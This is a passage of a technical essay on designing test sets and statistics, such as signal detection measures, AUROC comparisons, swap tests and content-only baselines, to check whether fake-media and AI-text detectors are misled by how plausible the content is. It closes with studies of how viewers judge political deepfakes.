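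Reversed sets are small and quick to build, and failure on one is easy to interpret. Success is not. The one probe that did well on the bracket test scored 0.956 there, but only 0.196 on ordinary role-play answers, where the other cues were not reversed. A detector that uses a cue backwards can look excellent on a reversed set, so the tester should always run the usual correlation as well. (von Klinski and colleagues also compare true and false answers after the same role-play instruction, which they call shared-persona prefill.)

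For most testers, the best set consists mostly of matched pairs, with a smaller group of same-origin pairs to measure the leak precisely.

### Why matching content is not enough

CrisisFake shows that posts with matched content can still contain clues to their origin. Each of its 3,000 units has four versions describing the same event: the original human post, the proofread post, the factual machine post and the emotional machine post. Yet in the first version of the separate corpus for training and calibration, 87 percent of the original human posts began with a leaked label such as "earthquake", compared with 17.2 percent of the factual machine posts. The factual machine posts also had the stray word "None" wrapped around them in 62.9 percent of cases. A classifier could have done very well by detecting this leftover metadata.

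Zhou and Zhan trained a simple classifier on seven surface features: retweet markers, user mentions, hashtags, links, em dashes, word count and character count. It separated original human posts from factual machine posts with an AUROC of 0.784. A classifier trained on the internal features of a published AI-text detector reached only 0.733 on the same comparison, and fell to 0.594 after they removed the markers, links and dashes and retrained it.

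Some of these differences probably came from the cleaning. Reviewers deleted hashtags and mentions that the language model had invented, but left those in the human posts. The fall to 0.594 doesn't prove that the dataset's construction caused every difference that was removed, because a model's real habits with hashtags or dashes would be an origin trace. The 0.594 result may also reflect differences in length, which the stripping left in place, rather than authorship. The tester has to decide for each feature whether the difference would exist outside the dataset.

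### Transformation bias and BIAS-ID

In images, the equivalent differences are often invisible. JPEG compression discards fine detail, and resizing blends neighbouring pixels. Both leave small-scale patterns like those detectors use, and both can destroy the patterns left by a generator. Xu and colleagues note that real images in training sets are mostly JPEGs, while generated ones are mostly PNGs, which lose no detail. A detector trained on such data can learn to classify compressed images as real. The two classes may also differ in original size, so resizing them to fit a detector's input shrinks one class and enlarges the other.

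In *BIAS-ID*, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026) call this uneven distribution of low-level properties a transformation bias and offer a way to test detectors for it. They distinguish it from a lack of robustness, which makes a detector get worse when compression destroys the traces it needs. A biased detector moves towards one verdict for both real and generated images.

Their test compares scores before and after a transformation. Let C(x) be the detector's score for image x, from 0 for real to 1 for generated, and let T be a transformation at some level, such as JPEG compression at quality 80. The score shift is

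$$\Delta_T(x)=C(T(x))-C(x).$$

The tester averages the shift separately over real and generated images. If both averages are near zero, the transformation hardly affects the detector. If they are similar in size with opposite signs, the detector may have become less certain but does not favour either class. If they don't cancel, Ricker and colleagues call the detector biased. They summarise this as the aggregated transformation sensitivity, or ATS:

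$$\mathrm{ATS}=\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l\in L}\left|\,\overline{\Delta}_l(\text{real})+\overline{\Delta}_l(\text{generated})\,\right|,$$

where L is the set of levels tested and the bars denote averages. ATS runs from 0 to 2.

To check the measure, they trained three small detectors on 800 photographs and 800 matching generated images, changing only the compression. The middle columns give the average shift over all the JPEG levels tested.

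| Training images | Shift, real images | Shift, generated images | ATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes randomly compressed | 0.077 | −0.030 | 0.053 |
| Only real images compressed | −0.489 | −0.571 | 1.059 |
| Only generated images compressed | 0.624 | 0.252 | 0.876 |

The second detector learned to treat compression as a sign of "real", and the third learned to treat it as a sign of "generated". A standard robustness test, which compresses both classes equally, gave very similar results for the two detectors.

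Ricker and colleagues then tested six published detectors on two collections of real images and matching generated ones, after applying JPEG and WebP compression, enlarging, shrinking, rotation and conversion to grey. On the main collection, the ATS for JPEG was 0.075 for B-Free, a detector designed to avoid dataset bias, and between 0.150 and 0.275 for four others. For AIDE it was 1.074, about the same as for the detector deliberately trained on mismatched files. Compression lowered AIDE's scores by an average of 0.547 for real images and 0.528 for generated ones, but its average accuracy rose slightly. A tester looking only at accuracy would therefore have concluded that compression helped. Every detector showed bias in at least some of the tests, and rotation and shrinking noticeably affected B-Free.

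ATS has a weakness too, because a detector counts as neutral only if the two shifts cancel. UnivFD, another of the six, gave real images an average score of 0.07 and generated ones 0.34. Under the heaviest JPEG compression, the averages were 0.45 and 0.48. Both moved close to 0.5, as they might if compression had simply destroyed the traces, but the shifts of 0.38 and 0.14 add up to 0.52 and count as bias. Reading the average scores alongside the ATS is therefore safer.

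Xu and colleagues tested the same problem by varying image format independently of origin. They made four versions of every image (unprocessed, JPEG, WebP and a simulated series of three reposts) and tried all 16 pairings of a real version with a generated one. They then compared pairings that differed only in which class had which format, such as JPEG photographs with WebP fakes and WebP photographs with JPEG fakes. For eight of ten trained detectors, the average difference in AUROC after the swap was between 5.7 and 35.7 points out of 100. NPR, the detector with the largest average difference, scored 13.2 in its worst pairing, compared with 50 for chance.

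Processing real and fake images the same way can reduce these differences. *Defake-o3* (2026) converts everything to high-quality JPEG, adjusts aspect ratios because square images were too common among its fakes, and balances aesthetic quality because recent generators often produce more polished pictures than real photographs. But after conversion, a photograph that was already a JPEG has been compressed twice and a generated PNG only once, so their compression histories still differ. File extensions can also mislead. Ricker and colleagues excluded one generator's images because the files were named as PNGs but had been JPEGs. Starting from uncompressed originals in both classes is better where possible.

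Larger samples also give more precise estimates. With 50 images per generator, the 95 percent confidence interval for AIDE's ATS was 0.223 wide. It narrowed to 0.071 with 500 images and 0.050 with 1,000. Fifty images per generator are enough to detect a bias as large as AIDE's, but detecting a small one takes several hundred.

BIAS-ID cannot measure a plausibility leak, as Ricker and colleagues acknowledge when they exclude content biases. A tester can quickly compress any photograph, but no standard operation makes the subject of a photograph less believable without changing anything else.

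### Filling the hard cells

Authentic but implausible items are scarce, and the tester needs evidence of their origin that does not depend on how they look. Good sources of images include cameras that the tester controls, original files obtained from their owners, and staged scenes. For text, supervised writers can defend an odd opinion that the tester assigns. For reports by AI agents, the tester can look for runs with surprising results and a log that the agent could not alter. Old archives also help, because posts from 2013, for example, predate modern language models, but the plausible items and the fakes in the test set should then concern the same period.

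Collecting strange videos from social media is easier but riskier, because the clips that are easiest to find are the most shared and may have been compressed more times than the ordinary clips in the next cell. The type of image can also be confounded with plausibility. Xu and colleagues examined a simple detector that compares images with the phrases "an AI-generated image" and "a real image". Genuine paintings, illustrations, 3D renders, screenshots and document pages scored 0.8 to 3.6 standard deviations closer to "AI-generated" than photographs did, while differences in subject matter moved the score by no more than 0.6. If the implausible column contained mostly artwork, the test would measure the detector's response to artwork.

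It is hard to generate plausible fabrications without giving them an unusual style. One method is to change very little of a real article. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, added and removed negations in *New York Times* articles, using a language model to find the most natural places. When articles had two changes, a detector trained on such examples told them from the originals with 53 percent accuracy, close to guessing. With six or ten changes, its accuracy was 65 percent. Not all the altered articles are plausible. In one example, a nominee for education secretary becomes an internet punch line for suggesting that some school officials should *not* be allowed to carry guns against grizzly bears, which no longer explains the ridicule. Raters would need to check for such edits before an article goes into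 the plausible cell.

To produce text written entirely by a machine, Zhou and Zhan trained their model on 60,576 records to turn fact cards into natural short posts. They gave it a length range and told it not to invent anything, but reviewers still found 321 seriously poor posts. The tester should make the implausible fabrications with the same model, settings and prompt as the plausible ones, and change only the facts. Otherwise the plausible texts might come from a careful professional generator and the implausible ones from a joke app.

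Instructions can also reveal the answer. In one family of tests, *Telling FIBS* (2026) has a model play a liar or an honest speaker for several turns, then deletes the instruction that assigned the role. Each of the four quadrants has 2,000 examples.

Every rating should also name the judge and the date. Claims staff who watch vans all day will rate the van clip differently from students recruited online, so the raters should resemble the people who will use the detector. The date matters because what people find plausible changes over time. Von Klinski and colleagues' role-play characters include a Ptolemaic astronomer, for whom the Earth's yearly journey around the Sun is false, though it is common knowledge today. If the detector contains a language model, the tester should also rate plausibility for that model, for example by asking it each question several times. The same study asked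 each question five times, with random variation switched on, to establish what its models would say by default.

Plausibility can change quickly. People who have seen a dozen genuine clips of deer in shops are unlikely to be surprised by another. If raters remember an event from the news, that memory also affects their scores. When a tester reuses a set after a year, new raters should score at least a sample of it, because some items may have become more or less plausible even though the files are the same.

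### Checklist

1. Write the origin question in one sentence and decide the borderline cases.
2. Establish each item's origin from records, without using its plausibility.
3. List the content cues and the differences in collection and processing.
4. Get plausibility ratings from people who do not know the origin, and record who they were and when they rated.
5. Fill all four cells, and match the ratings as well as the counts.
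6. Include some pairs with the same origin and different content.
7. Process all items alike, then test the detector with file formats swapped between the classes.
8. Train a simple classifier on surface features alone. If it predicts origin well, find out why before testing the detector.

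## Measuring how much plausibility drives the verdict

With a crossed test set, the insurer can run the video detector and count how often it flags the clips in each cell. Suppose it gets these flag rates, which are invented and serve for every worked calculation below:

| | Plausible scene | Implausible scene |
|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** | 5% | 35% |
| **Fabricated** | 40% | 90% |

The detector responds to both origin and plausibility. It flags many more fakes than recordings in each column, and many more implausible scenes than plausible ones in each row.

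### What an ordinary benchmark would report

Suppose the vendor tested the detector on a set in which 90% of the fakes were implausible and 90% of the real recordings were plausible. The detector would have performed respectably, detecting 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85% of the fakes and raising false alarms on 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 35% = 8% of the real recordings.

People defrauding the insurer fake footage of vans more often than deer, so 90 percent of the fakes it receives are plausible. Detection falls to 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 90% = 45%. False alarms stay at 8 percent because honest customers send the same footage as before. The same detector now misses 55 of every 100 fakes instead of 15.

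The mix of injected and natural errors in a test set can also decide which of two methods looks better. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined benchmarks in which a language model reads the log of a failed agent run and names the step that caused the failure. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1 and a simple word-based classifier that saw only one step at a time both scored 50.3 percent. The classifier found 65.7 percent of the errors that researchers had injected but only 20.0 percent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 percent of the injected errors and 54.5 percent of the natural ones. They tied because the test set contained 108 injected errors and 55 natural ones.

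A crossed set with equal numbers of cases in each cell gives 65 percent detection at 20 percent false alarms. This summary is fairer, but it still averages over a mix that somebody chose, so a tester should always publish the rates for all four cells too.

### The leak in log-odds

The simplest measure of plausibility's effect on the verdict is the difference along each row, which is 30 percentage points for authentic clips and 50 for fabricated ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues average two such differences in accuracy and call the result the content effect. It is 40 points for the detector. Qwen2.5-32B, when judging syllogisms, had a content effect of 34.8 points if it answered immediately and 9.6 if it reasoned in writing first.

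Differences in percentage points are easy to explain but hard to compare, because a flag rate has less room to move near 0 or 100 percent. Log-odds avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit. For a flag rate p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50 percent.

| | Plausible scene | Implausible scene | Leak (row difference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authentic** | −2.94 | −0.62 | 2.3 |
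| **Fabricated** | −0.41 | 2.20 | 2.6 |
| **Effect of origin (column difference)** | 2.5 | 2.8 | |

Making a scene implausible therefore moves the verdict almost as much as faking the clip does, so a detector that an insurer bought to catch fabrication also reacts strongly to odd scenes. Implausibility multiplies the odds of a flag by about 10 for authentic clips and 13.5 for fabricated ones, while fabrication multiplies them by about 13 for plausible scenes and 17 for implausible ones.

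### Sensitivity and threshold

The detector catches 40 percent of plausible fakes and 90 percent of implausible ones. This gap has two possible causes, which need different fixes. The detector might be worse at telling fakes from real recordings when the scene is plausible, or it might require more evidence before it flags a plausible one.

Signal detection theory separates them. It treats the scores of authentic and fabricated items as two bell curves, here of equal width, with a threshold somewhere along the axis. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in units of the curves' width. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the usual formulas, where H is the share of fakes flagged and FA the share of authentic items flagged:

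$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(z(H) + z(FA)\bigr).$$

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. A positive c means a bias against flagging.

| | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Plausible scenes** | −0.25 | −1.64 | 1.4 | 0.95 |
| **Implausible scenes** | 1.28 | −0.39 | 1.7 | −0.45 |

Sensitivity is fairly similar in the two columns, but the criterion shifts by 1.4, which is as large as the distance between fakes and recordings among plausible scenes. Most of plausibility's effect on the verdict therefore comes from this shift in the criterion.

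The raw percentages make the detector look better at implausible scenes than it is. It flags fakes more often than recordings, by 35 percentage points for plausible scenes and 55 for implausible ones. If d′ stayed at 1.4 while false alarms rose from 5 to 35 percent, the detector would catch 84 percent of fakes, a gap of 49 points. So 14 of the 20 extra points need no change in sensitivity.

Psychologists argued for years about how much plausibility drives judgments of syllogisms. Acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments differ more when the conclusion is unbelievable, and most theories took this to mean that people reason better in those cases. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants using signal detection. They found that believability did not generally affect how well people told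 valid from invalid arguments, though its effect varied with reasoning ability. They also warn that collecting more data makes the mistaken conclusion look firmer instead of correcting it.

In signal detection, hit and false alarm rates cannot show whether the threshold moved or both bell curves moved while the threshold stayed fixed (Singmann and Kellen, 2014, *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*). The tester can settle this for most software by looking up the threshold, but not for a language model that just answers "real" or "fake". If the insurer's detector has a single threshold, the scores must have moved, and an implausible scene adds about 1.3 bell-curve widths to an authentic clip's score and 1.5 to a fabricated clip's.

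Extreme criteria are common in such models. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96.2 percent of AI portraits but also called 68.2 percent of real photographs AI. These rates give a d′ of 1.3 and a c of −1.1.

### What this means for repair

The insurer can improve the detector without retraining it by setting a separate threshold for each column, because the detector can still distinguish plausible fakes from plausible recordings. On the evenly filled set, thresholds that give a 20 percent false alarm rate in each column would raise detection from 65 to 75 percent without changing the overall false alarm rate.

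In practice, the insurer would want to keep false alarms at 8 percent. When the false alarm rate is 8 percent in both columns, the detector catches 49 percent of plausible fakes and 60 percent of implausible ones.

| | Detection, one threshold | Detection, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor's benchmark (90% of fakes implausible)** | 85% | 59% |
| **Insurer's claims (90% of fakes plausible)** | 45% | 51% |

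The repair helps where the insurer needs it but scores very badly on the vendor's benchmark, so vendors have a good reason not to make it. Even with the repair, catching half the fakes is still poor, and doing much better at the same false-alarm rate requires a higher d′, which means better use of traces. Someone also has to estimate the plausibility of every incoming clip, and some of those estimates will be wrong.

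If low sensitivity had been the problem, changing the threshold would have helped very little. A detector that flags 20 percent of plausible recordings and 25 percent of plausible fakes has a d′ of 0.17 on plausible items, so its results on them are close to guessing at any threshold.

Dong and colleagues found that sensitivity and the criterion can also move separately inside language models. They studied whether models can distinguish cases that warrant an action, such as calling a tool, from cases that don't. Adding a suitable direction to a model's activations shifted its criterion without significantly changing its sensitivity. On one external benchmark, this raised Mistral-24B's rate of tool calls from 37 to 55 percent and moved its criterion from 0.39 to −0.13, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion, so anyone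 who retrains a detector should measure both again. Dong and colleagues also caution that a criterion estimated from yes-or-no labels is relative to the benchmark's mix of examples, so the insurer can compare c between its two columns but not with a figure from another test set.

Both formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 100 percent, because z is then infinite. The usual correction, given in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds half an item to the count of flags and one to the total. The corrected value then depends on sample size. With no flags among 50 recordings, the corrected z(FA) is −2.3, and with none among 500 it is −3.1. A d′ from a cell with no errors is therefore only approximate.

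### AUROC within and across plausibility levels

If the detector returns scores, the tester can compute AUROC separately for plausible and implausible clips. Each calculation compares fakes with recordings of similar plausibility, so an uneven mix of plausible and implausible clips cannot inflate it. Under the bell-curve assumption, the example gives 0.84 for plausible scenes and 0.88 for implausible ones. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) uses the same relation in reverse, d′ = √2 · z(AUROC), to measure the sensitivity of language models that give nearly the same answer to every text. A negative d′ means the ranking is inverted, which a bias towards one answer cannot cause.

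However, within-level AUROC is blind to the leak. Adding 10 to the score of every implausible clip would leave both figures exactly as they were. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (2020) makes the same objection to comparing AUROC between groups of patients, since the comparison ignores how people in one group rank against people in another. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) therefore adds two cross-group comparisons, which carry over directly:

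| Fabricated clips | Authentic clips | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Plausible | 0.84 |
| Implausible | Implausible | 0.88 |
| Implausible | Plausible | 0.98 |
| Plausible | Implausible | 0.54 |

The last row is the van against the deer, and the detector is barely better than guessing.

A pooled AUROC is an average of these four values, weighted by how many pairs of each kind the test set contains. It comes to 0.95 on the vendor's benchmark and 0.81 on the evenly filled set. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) found a similar fault in an earlier measure of bias, which changed with the class mix even when the bias stayed the same.

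### Regression with an interaction term

A logistic regression puts the leak, the effect of origin and the difference between the two leaks into one equation. Let F be 1 for fabricated clips and 0 for authentic ones, and let I be 1 for implausible scenes and 0 for plausible ones. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{flag})}{1-P(\text{flag})} = b_0 + b_1F + b_2I + b_3FI.$$

In the example, b₀ is −2.94, b₁ (the effect of origin for plausible scenes) is 2.54 and b₂ (the leak for authentic clips) is 2.33. The interaction, b₃, is 0.28, so the leak is 0.28 larger for fabricated clips than for authentic ones.

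With only four cells, the regression only restates the log-odds table. It becomes useful when the tester replaces I with the raters' average on a seven-point scale, or adds length, lighting and compression to check whether the leak remains after controlling for them. Trippas and colleagues note that the equal-variance signal detection model is equivalent to a probit regression, which uses the bell curve in place of log-odds. The probit coefficient for F is then d′ for plausible scenes, and the interaction is the difference in d′ between the columns.

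A "significant interaction" is hard to interpret without knowing which scale produced it. The interaction is 20 percentage points in raw percentages but a modest 0.28 in log-odds. Regression cannot adjust for a feature that nobody recorded, and noise in the plausibility ratings will usually make plausibility's effect on the verdict look smaller than it is.

### Swap tests on single items

The measures so far compare groups of clips, which may differ in some way the tester overlooked. A swap test instead compares the verdicts on two versions of one item that share the same origin, such as a doorway filmed once with a customer and once with a deer. The tester counts verdict changes in each direction separately, because opposite changes can cancel out in the flag rates.

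In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) used a swap test to find out which of their image models relied on a planted cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray. They took images without the cue that the model had not put in the class the cue accompanied in training, added the cue, and counted how often the prediction switched to that class. They called a model "spurious" if the prediction switched more than 85 percent of the time, and "normal" if it switched less than 10 percent of the time for every cue and class.

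It also matters which changed answers a tester counts. In one of the benchmarks that Xu and Gao audited, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the faulty step in 310 of 311 runs, because of how the benchmark's makers injected the errors. Small models fine-tuned on these runs found the faulty step at least 99.7 percent of the time. Xu and Gao then added task-related reasoning to the later steps and left the error where it was. The fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by between 31 and 99 points. Yet at most 8.4 percent of their answers moved to the new last step with reasoning, which is the step a model that simply followed the cue would have chosen. A tester who counted only those answers would have concluded that the cue hardly mattered.

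Swaps need controls because the edit itself may disturb the detector. Xu and Gao gave the same added text to one of the models before fine-tuning, and it lost only 4.5 points. The insurer could make an equally large edit that doesn't change plausibility, such as replacing the customer with another customer. If the detector is a language model whose answers vary between runs, the tester should also submit some unchanged clips twice. Even a well-controlled swap shows only that the detector responds to the particular deer and doorways tested.

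### Content-only baselines

Researchers can use a content-only baseline to check a benchmark before testing a detector on it. The idea became well known through natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the answer.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labelled 67 percent of one popular dataset correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34 percent. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had taken shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they often added "nobody" or "no" and sometimes mentioned a cat, probably because so many of the premises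 described dogs.

Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test set into easy items, which the classifier got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three models that also saw the premise scored 86.5 percent overall but 72.7 percent on the hard items. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) applied the test to ten datasets in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their classifier did significantly better than always guessing the most common label on six datasets, and on one of those it beat the best published result for models that used both sentences.

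The problem persists when a language model writes the data. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in machine-written datasets. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on human-written ones, so generating fakes with several models may not remove a clue the models share.

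The baseline has already revealed flaws in tests of origin. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) examined methods for deciding whether a text or image was in a model's training data in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. On eight published test sets, classifiers that did not use the model did better than the best reported methods. In one set, the training texts came from before 2017 and the others from after 2023. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, the best published method identified 43.2 percent of the training texts. Checking the dates mentioned in each text identified 52.3 percent, and a classifier that counted words identified 94.7 percent.

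The simplest content-only baseline flags every implausible clip, like the imaginary detector described earlier. On the vendor's benchmark, which has equal numbers of fakes and recordings, the baseline is right 90 percent of the time and the insurer's detector 88.5 percent. On the evenly filled set, the baseline's accuracy falls to 50 percent and the detector's to 72.5 percent. The detector therefore does use traces, although the vendor's benchmark gives no evidence of this. A successful baseline shows that a benchmark can be solved without traces, but not how any particular detector solves it.

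Xu and Gao suggest measuring residual accuracy, the detector's accuracy on the items the baseline gets wrong. On the vendor's benchmark, the baseline gets the deer recordings and the van fakes wrong. The detector gets 52.5 percent of these right, compared with 92.5 percent of the rest. This measure needs enough items on which the baseline fails. When Xu and Gao used the point where reasoning stops as the baseline, it failed on one run out of 311, far too few to learn anything from.

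A dataset can contain shortcuts even if a partial-input baseline fails on it. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) constructs datasets in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together determine the label, but neither word alone helps predict it. Suppose a video dataset has real recordings of vans by day and deer by night, and fakes of vans by night and deer by day. A baseline given only the subject or only the lighting would fail, but a detector given both could classify every video correctly without examining any traces of how it was made. Feng and colleagues found a milder case in real data, where adding just the last noun of the premise let a hypothesis-only model solve 15 percent of the items it had previously failed.

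Nobody can test every combination of cues. A detector can pass every test described here and still fail, as lie-detection probes inside language models illustrate.

### Why an attribution map does not prove a leak

Feature-attribution methods mark the parts of an input that supposedly contributed most to a model's output, usually as a heat map. If the map for the deer clip highlights the deer, the detector may have flagged the clip because deer do not belong in pharmacies, or because of compression noise in the fur, which would be a trace. The map cannot distinguish these explanations because it shows only a location. A map that scores each region separately also represents combinations badly, and the clip is implausible because it combines a deer with a pharmacy, each of which is ordinary on its own.

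Attribution maps can also highlight features that a model does not use. Adebayo and colleagues compared their spurious and normal models and found that the maps sometimes indicated reliance on the planted cue in models that did not use it. *Feature salience* (2026) concludes that these maps are driven by how much a feature stands out, rather than how informative it is for the task. A map might therefore highlight an implausible object, such as a deer in a pharmacy, even if the detector does not use it.

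A map that looks harmless is no better as evidence. Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. None of the explanation methods tested helped participants notice that a model relied on a particular cue when they did not know what cue to look for. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for moderately rich classes of model, two of the most popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. The paper adds that running the model many times on suitable inputs can work better, and a swap test does this.

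*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reports a positive result for a method that replaces the image or the text in an input and records which replacement changes the prediction. In a medical dataset with a planted hospital token, the method perfectly distinguished shortcut-driven predictions from normal ones (AUROC 1.000). But the evaluation included only shortcut cases in which the model had verifiably followed the planted cue. The method also relies on swapping content, unlike an ordinary heat map, which is best used to suggest which swap to try next.

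### How many items a test needs

With n clips in each of two cells, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference between their flag rates is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For fabricated clips, with rates of 40 and 90 percent, the numerator is 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. A margin of 10 points requires about 127 clips per cell, or roughly 500 in all. Halving the margin to 5 points requires four times as many, about 2,000.

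Smaller leaks take larger samples to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a leak of 10 points, such as the difference between 40 and 50 percent, the tester needs about 385 clips per cell. Pairs with the same origin are much more efficient, because the two versions of a clip share most of what makes it easy or hard to judge. If 12 percent of the verdicts change in one direction and 2 percent in the other, about 100 pairs are enough. Confirming the interaction of 0.28 in log-odds would take over 4,000 clips per cell, and hardly any decision depends on it.

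These figures assume independent clips. If the insurer cuts ten clips from each camera, and the verdicts on clips from one camera have a correlation of 0.1, it needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many clips, so 127 becomes about 240. Laubrock's newspaper test used 103 text segments from only 14 articles. To calculate the uncertainty, Laubrock resampled whole articles together with the AI versions made from them. A tester with several clips per scene should likewise resample whole scenes.

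## Deepfakes judged by viewers and by image, video and speech detectors

The most direct measurements of a plausibility leak in video come from studies of people watching deepfakes, which are synthetic recordings of real people saying or doing things they never did. Researchers can make several deepfakes of one politician that differ only in the script, then see which viewers become suspicious.

### The same footage with different messages

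For *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (2025), Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber commissioned three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives. In the plausible one, Pelosi says that Republicans and Democrats should come closer together, which resembles things she has said. In the two implausible ones, she attacks her own party or praises her opponents. All three used the same real footage, background and tone of voice, and participants rated them as similar in quality.

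In July 2022, 601 Americans each watched one video and wrote down their thoughts about it. The question did not mention credibility, because asking about it might have made people suspicious. Coders then sorted the answers:

| Response | Plausible deepfake | Implausible deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the video as authentic | 69.6% | 38.5% |
| Doubted that it was authentic | 7.4% | 18.7% |
| Were sure that it was fake | 3.7% | 20.5% |

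The remaining answers were mostly opinions about Pelosi or her politics. In the last two rows combined, 11.1 percent of viewers suspected the plausible deepfake and 39.2 percent suspected the implausible ones. The odds of suspicion were about five times as high for an implausible message (odds ratio 5.13, 95 percent confidence interval 3.45 to 7.63). That is a leak of 1.6 in log-odds, compared with 2.6 for fabricated clips in the insurer's imaginary detector.

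When explaining their judgments, viewers of the implausible deepfakes mentioned an artificial or manipulated look much more often than viewers of the plausible one (41.8 against 15.6 percent). The visible flaws can't have been identical, because different scripts need different mouth movements, but the footage was the same and the quality ratings were similar, so the message probably accounts for most of this gap. People who find a statement hard to believe may look harder for flaws, or more readily count what they see as a flaw. This is another example of the criminalist's paradox. If a viewer reports both an odd mouth and an out-of-character speech, the speech may have made the mouth look odd, so the two observations may not be independent evidence.

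Some viewers of the plausible deepfake also noticed something wrong, but explained it differently. The most common reason for doubt, mentioned by 40.0 percent, was that Pelosi seemed insincere. One person wrote, "She looked a little weird, like she was saying this under duress." Others thought she was reading from a script. These viewers may well have noticed a real trace of fabrication but attributed it to Pelosi because the message was believable. So people may miss a deepfake even when its flaws are visible.

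The experiment varied plausibility only among the fakes. The one authentic video was plausible, so we can't tell from the results how viewers would have treated a real recording of Pelosi attacking her own party. Viewers were far less likely to accept a deepfake than the authentic video (an odds ratio of 0.07), but two of the three deepfakes were implausible, so part of that difference is due to plausibility rather than origin.

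Participants who said they cared more about accurate information were no better at telling deepfakes from the authentic video, and were slightly less likely to call a video fake. Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly.

An earlier experiment by the same group, *They would never say anything like this!* (2024), randomly assigned 829 people to read or watch either a politician's authentic speech or a version forged to include a radical right-wing populist message. Participants had difficulty telling the deepfake from the authentic video. When they did doubt the deepfake, they were more likely to cite the distance between its content and reality than a technical glitch. The forged speech was also more extreme than the authentic one, so plausibility and origin changed together. The experiment therefore shows which reasons people give for their suspicion, but not how much of it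 a real speech with the same message would have attracted.

### What people say and how they say it

A larger set of experiments seems to point the other way. In *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) tested 2,215 recruited participants, mostly on 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. They showed each speech in different formats and measured how often people correctly judged whether it was real or fabricated. The table gives results for the first experiment, a repeat with visitors to a website, and a later experiment in which software trained on the presidents' voices replaced the voice actors.

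| Format | 501 recruited participants | 41,313 website visitors | 1,006 participants, synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 43% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 65% (with or without subtitles) | 62% |
| Audio | 81% | 74% | 65% |
| Video with audio | 86% | 83% | 74% |

Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said. The Pelosi experiment appears to contradict this, because suspicion more than tripled when only the message varied.

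The two results are compatible because they measure different things. The transcript scores measure how useful the content was for telling real speeches from fabricated ones. At 57 percent it was nearly useless, presumably because the invented scripts were about as believable as the real ones. Such a cue cannot raise anyone's accuracy, but it can still push verdicts on individual speeches toward "real" or "fake", which is what a leak does. The Pelosi experiment measured that push and could not measure usefulness. The website visitors' 43 percent even suggests that the scripts misled them, since guessing at random or always answering "fake" would score 50.

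Results for two individual videos offer weak support for this reading. In another of the experiments, 302 people judged videos from a set of 60. The real video they most often mistook for a fake shows Barack Obama, caught by an open microphone, talking to the Russian politician Dmitry Medvedev. The deepfake they most often mistook for real has Trump speaking of his phenomenal respect for women. The videos look like political versions of the deer and the van, since the first shows a real scene that few people expect and the second an invented remark that suits the speaker. But the sound may also explain the errors, because an open-microphone recording may be rough and the Trump clip used a synthetic voice, which generally made fakes harder to spot (participants caught 72 percent of fakes with synthetic voices and 83 percent of those with voice actors).

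When the synthetic voices improved, accuracy on audio fell from 81 to 65 percent, while accuracy on transcripts hardly changed. Viewers who can no longer hear the difference have little besides content to judge by. The fakes in all these experiments are several years old, so the accuracy figures probably overstate how well people detect current ones, and plausibility may well influence their judgments more now.

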